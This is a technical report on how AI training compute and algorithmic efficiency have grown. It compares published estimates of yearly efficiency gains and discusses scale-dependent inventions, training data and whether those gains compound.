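| Notable language models (Epoch AI) | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Epoch AI tested its 2024 growth rates by projecting forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Growth of 4× to 5× a year gave 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes its estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. This is a weak test, because the data behind those rates already included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got rates between 3.2× and 6.9× a year, depending on which models it included. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

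### Why the growth rates differ

Much of the gap between the 3.4-month and 5.7-month doubling times comes from the different periods they cover. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. Training compute did grow very fast in the mid-2010s, at least among prominent models.

The AlphaGo systems distort estimates of compute growth. If each took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, they used far more than any other system from 2017, which makes growth look faster before them and slower after them. Epoch AI treats them as outliers. Including them lowered its estimate of frontier growth since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year.

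Training compute was already growing fast before 2017. GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, took about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, a doubling every 3.5 months. The GNMT total is a guess. OpenAI had hardware details for a smaller training run and multiplied its compute by 32, the geometric middle of a range from 10 to 100, to estimate the total for the production system. At either end of that range, the doubling time is still between three and four months.

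Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the later slowdown. Early deep learning experiments used little of the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

The estimated growth rate depends as much on which models are counted as on which years. Language models began well below the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020, so a trend that starts in 2017 includes that catch-up growth. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5× a year after mid-2020, though the 90% interval runs from 3.1× to 7.3×. "Notable" models also include many small ones that became well known for their methods. Sevilla and colleagues chose their large-scale group by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fitted the choice, so their ten-month figure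 deserves little weight.

The growth rate for frontier language models best fits a forecast about the most capable general models. The difference between that rate and similar ones is modest over a year or two but compounds. After five years, growth of 5.3× a year gives about three times as much compute as growth of 4.2×.

### Disclosed totals and outside estimates

Epoch AI's public list puts disclosed and estimated totals in the same column, without marking which is which. The total for Llama 3.1-405B is reliable because Meta published the model's size and token count. The totals for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP), GPT-4.5 (2.1 × 10^26), Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26) and Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) are outside estimates. Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit for most of its 2026 models but not a total for each one.

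The most recent part of the trend is therefore the least certain. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Growth of 5× a year from there would imply a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Developers may have done a run that large without disclosing it, or growth in the largest runs may have slowed.

Random errors in individual FLOP totals mostly cancel out over a long trend, but a bias shared by the newest totals does not. Epoch AI's figure of 5× growth a year corresponds to a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the totals for the newest models were all three times too high, the rise would be about 3,300-fold and the growth rate would fall to 4.1× a year.

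## How algorithmic efficiency is estimated

Researchers can't measure algorithmic improvement directly, the way a developer can count its chips, so they have to infer it. Their central estimates range from 1.7× to about 60× a year, partly because of noise and partly because the studies cover different tasks, stages of training and kinds of progress.

### Retraining models to a fixed accuracy

The simplest method fixes a level of performance and tracks how much compute it takes to get there. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs, mostly from public code, until each did at least as well, and counted the FLOP:

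training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

By 2019, a design called EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, took about 2.6 times more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet but used 4.3 times less compute overall because it needed 11 times fewer passes. The 44-fold reduction took seven years, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, and efficiency improved 1.7× a year.

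Hernandez and Brown counted the compute themselves, so they did not have to guess at details that developers keep secret, but small choices still affected the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell when training the newer models, which often raised those models' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

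The choice of target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the measured pace of progress could vary about tenfold between easy and hard targets. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer ones save little. A hard target may be out of reach for old methods with almost any amount of compute, which makes the saving look enormous. The estimate also depends on the task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving between a 2014 model and a 2017 one, equivalent to the required compute halving every six months.

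### Regression across many models

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to 124 image classifiers that predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, dataset size and year of publication, so they did not have to choose a single target. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute and data, the year accounts for the difference in the formula. The method therefore counts anything that improved over time and is missing from the formula as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain.

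The part of their formula that concerns compute is:

effective compute (logarithm) = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

Compute is measured relative to AlexNet's. One year adds 0.159, the same as multiplying compute by e^(0.159 / 0.154), or about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu's headline estimate is slightly slower, with effective compute doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5× a year. Their 95% interval for the doubling time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to growth of 8× to 1.4× a year.

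They found no clear sign that newer methods made better use of a given amount of data. Overall, better algorithms contributed about as much to progress in image classification as additional compute did.

### A scaling law with time built in

The most widely used estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It starts from the same loss formula by Hoffmann and colleagues as Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model, with letters in place of the fitted numbers:

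L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The researchers replaced N (parameters) and D (training text) with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

effective parameters = N × e^(g × t)

effective data = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data, respectively. The formula treats a recent model as if it were larger and trained on more text than it actually was.

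Neither rate is directly visible in the data. The fit shows how quickly the data term of the loss shrinks as D grows, which is the exponent β, and how quickly the same term shrinks from one year to the next, called β_year. Dividing the two gives h = β_year / β, and the same division for the parameter term gives g. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

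doubling time of effective compute = ln 2 / (g + h)

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The researchers fitted the formula to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They dropped E, the irreducible loss, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and report that this did not change the doubling time in practice. They estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 doublings a year, or growth of 2^1.43 ≈ 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. The interval corresponds to 1.8× to 6.3× a year.

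The central estimate changed little when the researchers varied the formula. They compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months. The uncertainty range was less stable, and the paper's conference version widened the 90% interval to roughly 2 to 22 months, or efficiency gains of 64× down to 1.5× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 study for a range of 2× to 6× a year, which matches the earlier, narrower interval.

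From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. The researchers warn that no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute. Nobody trained language models on huge amounts of compute in 2014, so it is unknown how the methods of that time would have performed at that scale.

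Progress was also uneven. The transformer alone, the design behind nearly all current language models, raised algorithmic efficiency about 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 46×), equal to nearly two years of average progress.

The estimate covers only pretraining. It relies on pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses gains from that stage. It also cannot separate better algorithms from cleaner text, because both lower the loss for a given amount of data.

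### When laboratories' software differs

The formula assumes that every developer has equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. Such differences can bias the estimate because developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

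If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains to the data and understates algorithmic progress. It overstates progress if developers with weak algorithms compensate by using more data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers' software is assumed to vary.

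Whitfill also gives a reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit across published models. The rate of progress is β_year / β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole estimate, it would fall from 2.7× a year to 1.1×.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Progress as slow as 1.1× a year is also hard to reconcile with the 1.7× that Hernandez and Brown measured by retraining models, though they studied image models. The objection is better read as a reason for more uncertainty than as evidence that progress was slow.

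Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) relax the assumption of equal software in a newer study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression gives each major developer its own efficiency factor. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft trained its small phi models partly on synthetic text, which may explain some of its lead.

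After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by the whole field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5× a year, measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods, and not far from the older 2.7×. But the correction is incomplete, because among models from the same developer and period, the 90th percentile was still 41 times more efficient than the 10th. If developers choose the size of a run partly by how well a particular recipe works, Whitfill's problem remains.

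### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve mathematics problems. Epoch AI's study of 38 benchmarks, the source of the 6× estimate mentioned earlier, measures progress in those abilities. It gives each of 179 models a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best reproduce 1,324 published results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach.

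The researchers then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k without mixing in better algorithms, they used models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. Three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points of capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore:

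e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it have large effects on the estimate. The Llama 2 family (k = 0.20) gives an estimate of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 (k = 0.12) gives 20×. The researchers could not explain why extra compute improved Llama 3.1 so little. Across the three families, the 95% intervals range from 1× to 50×. Later experiments also cast doubt on the formula's assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

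Other ways of analysing the same data gave different answers:

- Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7× to 3.5× a year. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so this method credits compute with some of the algorithms' gains.
- Fitting compute and release date together, by ordinary least squares, gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×.
- Finding later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gave a median of 10×, with results from 2× to 400×.

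The researchers trust the direct matches least. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that one pair to a full year would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

Whitfill and colleagues used a separate statistical model for their work on time horizons and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×. The lower estimates for language models cluster around 3×, but most of the intervals include rates several times faster.

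### How fast others catch up

The estimates that show the fastest progress measure how quickly the compute needed to match a score falls after a model first reaches it. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher listed every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models.

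The median line fell 16× a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data fell 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×. Individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. The most extreme line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. Inventions made in that week don't explain the difference. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, two models that some critics consider inefficient for their size, the weighted average was 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

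Scher also checked the trend against one pair of models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so it uses many more tokens and costs more to run. Some of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from moving work from training to use. Developers have also trained recent models for the kinds of tasks in the index, which raises their scores relative to older models. Scher's overall judgement for catch-up was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

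Prices suggest a slower pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a study that split the yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed test score into about 1.3× from better hardware and about 3× from better algorithms. The study used openly available models to estimate the algorithmic share, so that shrinking profit margins would not distort it. The 3× is close to the 2.7× for pretraining, but the agreement is only weak support because the study measured the cost of running models, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run need not make it cheaper to train.

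### Why catch-up can outpace the frontier

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much better the largest runs perform than they would have with older methods. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly, but they have to estimate frontier progress by extrapolating from smaller runs, because no developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 2019 methods for comparison.

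Developers catching up to an existing model have help that the first developer to reach that level lacked. They can distil the existing model, learn from published methods, and know that the target is achievable. DistilBERT, for example, was distilled from Google's BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of its training compute. If the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP, distilling it can produce an equivalent with less compute, but it does not let anyone get a better model by spending another 10^25 FLOP.

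Algorithmic progress could be faster at the frontier than at lower levels of performance if extra compute brings ever smaller returns. Old methods might then need an enormous amount of compute to match the newest model, so better algorithms would save more compute at the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues adjusted MMLU-Pro scores so that random guessing earns zero, then tracked the smallest model to score at least 15%. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or at least 60× a year. Progress shared across the field accounted for only a factor of 7.5, and the rest came from particular developers' methods and from unusually efficient models.

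At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute. That share may be too high, because they probably assumed far more compute for GPT-4.5 than Epoch AI does. They estimate that the compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold, from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to GPT-4.5. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 by 5,000 would put the Llama model at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, much less than GPT-3 used in 2020. The study's data also end in March 2025, before Anthropic's comparatively low-compute models of 2026.

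The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a small company could train a model as capable as today's best. Forecasts of the effective compute of next year's largest run need the frontier rate, and using 16× or 60× there would probably give far too high an answer.

### Comparing the estimates

The most explicit attempt to combine this evidence is an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter by Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study of language models and the 2025 study of benchmarks. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year across all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He describes this as a personal view that might change from day to day, not Epoch AI's position.

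The table converts the main estimates to yearly factors. Where a study gives no interval, the last column says so.

| Source | Method | Stage of training | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining to AlexNet's accuracy | All training, image models | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Regression on accuracy | All training, image models | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
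| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Scaling law with time | Pretraining | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×; later 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer factors | Mostly pretraining | About 3.5× | None given |
| Epoch AI, main method | Benchmark scale, slope from Llama families | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
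| Epoch AI, direct matches | Later models that match earlier ones | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Epoch AI, least squares | Compute and date fitted together | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| MIRI | Catch-up at fixed scores | Mostly pretraining | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter | Judgement from the literature | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

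Ho's figure exceeds most of the pretraining estimates partly because it includes post-training, for which there is little public data. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly 10× on tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic's safety policy has used an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training, without giving a derivation. If that figure were right and the gains compounded with 3× from pretraining, the total would be 9× a year, close to Ho's guess. This agreement is weak evidence because nobody outside the laboratories can measure the post-training part.

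Ho also doubts that the rate is as high as 10× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better training data, and some from methods that help more at larger scales. Even so, independent approaches yield estimates of several-fold improvement a year. For pretraining at the frontier, 3× is a reasonable working figure, and 6× is a plausible faster case. A forecast that includes post-training needs a higher figure and a much wider range.

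The rate may also have changed since these studies, whose data end in 2023 or 2025. The benchmark study found that the leading models' capability scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. That finding is tentative because the method falsely detected a change in 38% of simulated cases without one, and the scores reflect compute as well as algorithms. More recently, METR examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster development need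 not mean that efficiency is improving twice as fast, but it is a reason to think rates from 2023 may be too low for 2026.

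## Why effective compute is not a single number

Most of the yearly rates in the previous section treat algorithmic progress as one multiplier. At 3× a year, a new recipe needs a third of the compute of last year's, whether in a student's experiment or the world's largest run. Research since late 2025 suggests that the saving depends on the size of the run, and that much of it comes from better training text. Models can also do much better by computing for longer after training, which a multiplier on training compute leaves out.

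### Parallel lines and diverging lines

On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, models of different sizes trained with the same recipe fall roughly on a rising line. A better recipe produces a second line above and to the left of the first. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between them. If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same everywhere and one multiplier describes it.

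Epoch AI's benchmark study assumes parallel lines. In its formula, capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, algorithmic progress raises b and leaves the slope k alone. If a new recipe also raises the slope from k₁ to k₂, the gain over the old recipe becomes:

efficiency gain = e^((b₂ − b₁) / k₁) × compute^((k₂ − k₁) / k₁)

The first factor is the usual fixed multiplier, and the second grows with the size of the run. If the new line is 10% steeper, the second factor is compute^0.1. A run 100,000 times larger then gets a gain about 3.2 times larger, even if nobody has invented anything new.

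Epoch AI raised this possibility in an appendix and left it for future work. The slopes it measured differed between model families, but each family had only about five models, so much of the difference could be noise.

### Small gains in small experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had inferred from published results.

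They began with ablations. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing how and where the model rescales its internal numbers. A modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67× over a simpler one. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, a formula applied inside each layer, gave 1.17×. Different learning rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

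Multiplying the increases from reverting four components one at a time predicted that reverting them together would raise the compute needed 3.55-fold, but it rose only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

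At about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, which reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying by estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) brings the total to about 60×, which is hundreds of times smaller than 22,000×.

### Larger gains in larger runs

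Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs with between roughly 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP to see whether the gap would close with scale. The transformer's advantage instead grew from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16. By contrast, the gap between a modern transformer and one with 2017-style components barely changed with scale, so the later refinements seem to have improved efficiency by a roughly constant factor.

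They analysed a second scale-dependent change mathematically. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers attributed the earlier advice partly to the small size of the models it was based on. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute as runs get larger.

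Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 10^23 FLOP and estimated a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. The move to transformers accounted for 846× and the corrected balance of parameters and text for nearly 10×. Together, these make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

For 2023, they put the compute of a typical frontier run at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gives a total of 6,930×, about a third of the 22,000-fold estimate. That equals 2.2× a year since 2012, a little slower than the 2.8× a year they calculate from the older study's rounded doubling time of eight months.

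### How one invention can look like steady progress

If the gain from an invention grows with compute, it keeps growing as training runs get larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with an imaginary world in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their runs. Suppose the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. A researcher who compares each year's models with LSTMs would then record a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 39% a year, although the algorithms had not changed since 2018.

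Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growing compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress. The growth rate they calculate also depends heavily on the older method chosen for comparison. For a series of modern mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute, they calculate that efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but a developer who already uses transformers can expect only the constant twofold gain.

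*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, estimates how much efficiency would have improved if the largest runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025. The estimated gain is 155× instead of 21,400×, which means efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers.

This does not show how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might have looked for methods that help smaller runs and found more of them, but nobody has tested this.

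### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17, so the claim about 10^23 FLOP extrapolates the results by five orders of magnitude for transformers and more than six for LSTMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the essay in which Anson Ho gave the 10× estimate, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and notes that the strength of scale-dependence could change with scale.

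The extrapolated gain is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. By a rough calculation, a straight line on logarithmic axes through the two measured gains, 6.3× and 26×, reaches about 14,000× at 10^23 FLOP, but it would reach only about 1,400× if the second measurement had been 17×. The measured gains also depend on training settings. For a small LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues cut the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by switching off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs for large runs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

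In revised figures published in November 2026, the two measured gains rose slightly, to 7.9× and 29×, while the extrapolated total for 2023 fell from 6,930× to 3,360×. Varying the assumptions gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for 88% of the central estimate.

The training run that the study treats as frontier is also small, because it follows the trend for all notable models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that the study uses for 2023. Applying the study's results to the largest models would mean extrapolating even further.

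Some of the changes that the study treats as independent of scale may depend on it. Forethought cites two papers on mixture-of-experts designs that found gains growing with compute. One estimated a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2×. If either estimate is right, scale matters more than they thought. There is good support for the direction of their main result, that transformers pull further ahead of LSTMs as runs grow, but the size of the effect at modern scales is close to a guess.

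### Advances that need scale and advances that do not

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted inventions by whether they need scale. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, in small training runs but helps a lot in large ones, and compute-independent if it gives a similar gain in both. From published results, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts designs, and classed both as compute-dependent. Compute-independent advances had smaller gains, such as 1.7× for rotary position encoding, a newer way of encoding word order.

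These estimates are rough. The upper figure for mixture of experts, for example, comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also differ in many other ways, including the chips they were trained on.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes. The table gives each method's efficiency relative to the unmodified model, so a figure below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The first two methods restrict attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones.

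| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention combined | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their two categories, since the attention methods improved with size and the others helped at both sizes. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by about half when the model slightly more than doubled in size, and the attention methods only stopped hurting performance. The runs also ended after 50,000 training steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, and two sizes so close together are weak evidence about frontier models. The experiment still suggests that an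 advance can lose value as runs grow.

### Better data as a source of efficiency

Loss on a fixed text collection can show that one architecture is better than another, but it is a poor way to compare training text, because each model does best on text like the text it was trained on. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran no experiments on data and took their 3× estimate from other work.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Developers pay heavily for such material, and the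 data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each earned around $1 billion a year.

Millidge admitted that the argument rested on experience in the field and proposed a test. Researchers could train models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute each time, and see where the gains come from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, did nearly that. The researchers chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger set filtered with the help of trained classifiers. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy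 tests, mostly multiple choice.

At the largest budget, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 cut compute only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains also overstated the combined gain in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

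The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that this material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have ranked the collections differently.

The gain from filtered data probably differs for the largest models. Careful selection matters a great deal for a small model because it can hold little, but a large one can absorb lower-quality text without much harm. Aggressive filtering may also leave too little text, forcing developers to train a large model on the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that filtering stops being worthwhile with enough compute. If so, the advantage from filtered data shrinks with scale while the advantage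 from transformers grows, so a result at 10^19 FLOP is weak evidence of how the two compare at 10^26.

The experiment left out synthetic text and material written by paid experts, which may matter more at the frontier than web filtering. Ho thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependence does, because models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's relatively low-compute models of 2026 fit this view, though better post-training methods could also explain them.

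In early 2019, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. A program called nanochat now trains a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction could break down into 8× from better data, 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from software that uses the chips better. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that a 600-fold fall in cost can happen without a single large invention.

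### Whether gains compound

Multiplying yearly rates over many years assumes that each gain lasts. Gains from cheaper hardware do, since a chip that delivers twice the FLOP per dollar does so for any model, but algorithmic gains may not. Suppose a new filter doubles the efficiency of 2023 models, and a new training method doubles that of 2025 models. The total gain is fourfold only if the filter still helps the 2025 models. It no longer helps if they are large enough to do without it, or if developers now judge them on abilities that the filter does not improve.

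On this view, a forecast that compounds 3× a year for six years will be much too high. It implies a 729-fold gain, whereas the data-and-recipe experiment found about 15× over the six years from 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* likewise estimates that all improvements to core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer, total less than 10×. It adds that gains from software that makes better use of chips are limited, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

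The reply is that the most important improvements have lasted. Transformers still beat LSTMs, the 2022 rule for balancing parameters and text still beats the 2020 one, and both advantages grow with scale. Small experiments miss that growth, which is one reason the 15× figure may be too low. Some direct evidence also suggests that gains accumulate over long periods. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, about 2.5× a year.

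That evidence comes from a fixed target that is now very easy. It shows that researchers can keep reducing the compute needed for seven years, but not that the same methods would reduce it as much on a run of 10^26 FLOP. Both sides are probably right about different improvements. Architectural changes have lasted, while gains from filtering data and tuning to particular benchmarks look more temporary. Temporary gains have little effect on a forecast over one or two years, because few methods become obsolete that quickly. They matter a great deal over a decade, but no published estimate separates them from the lasting gains.

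### Compute at use time

Effective compute describes the training run, but a finished model's performance also depends on how much compute it may use on each task. Developers call this test-time compute and usually measure it in tokens. A model that can write a long chain of reasoning, test its own code or start again after a mistake solves problems it would fail if it had to answer quickly.

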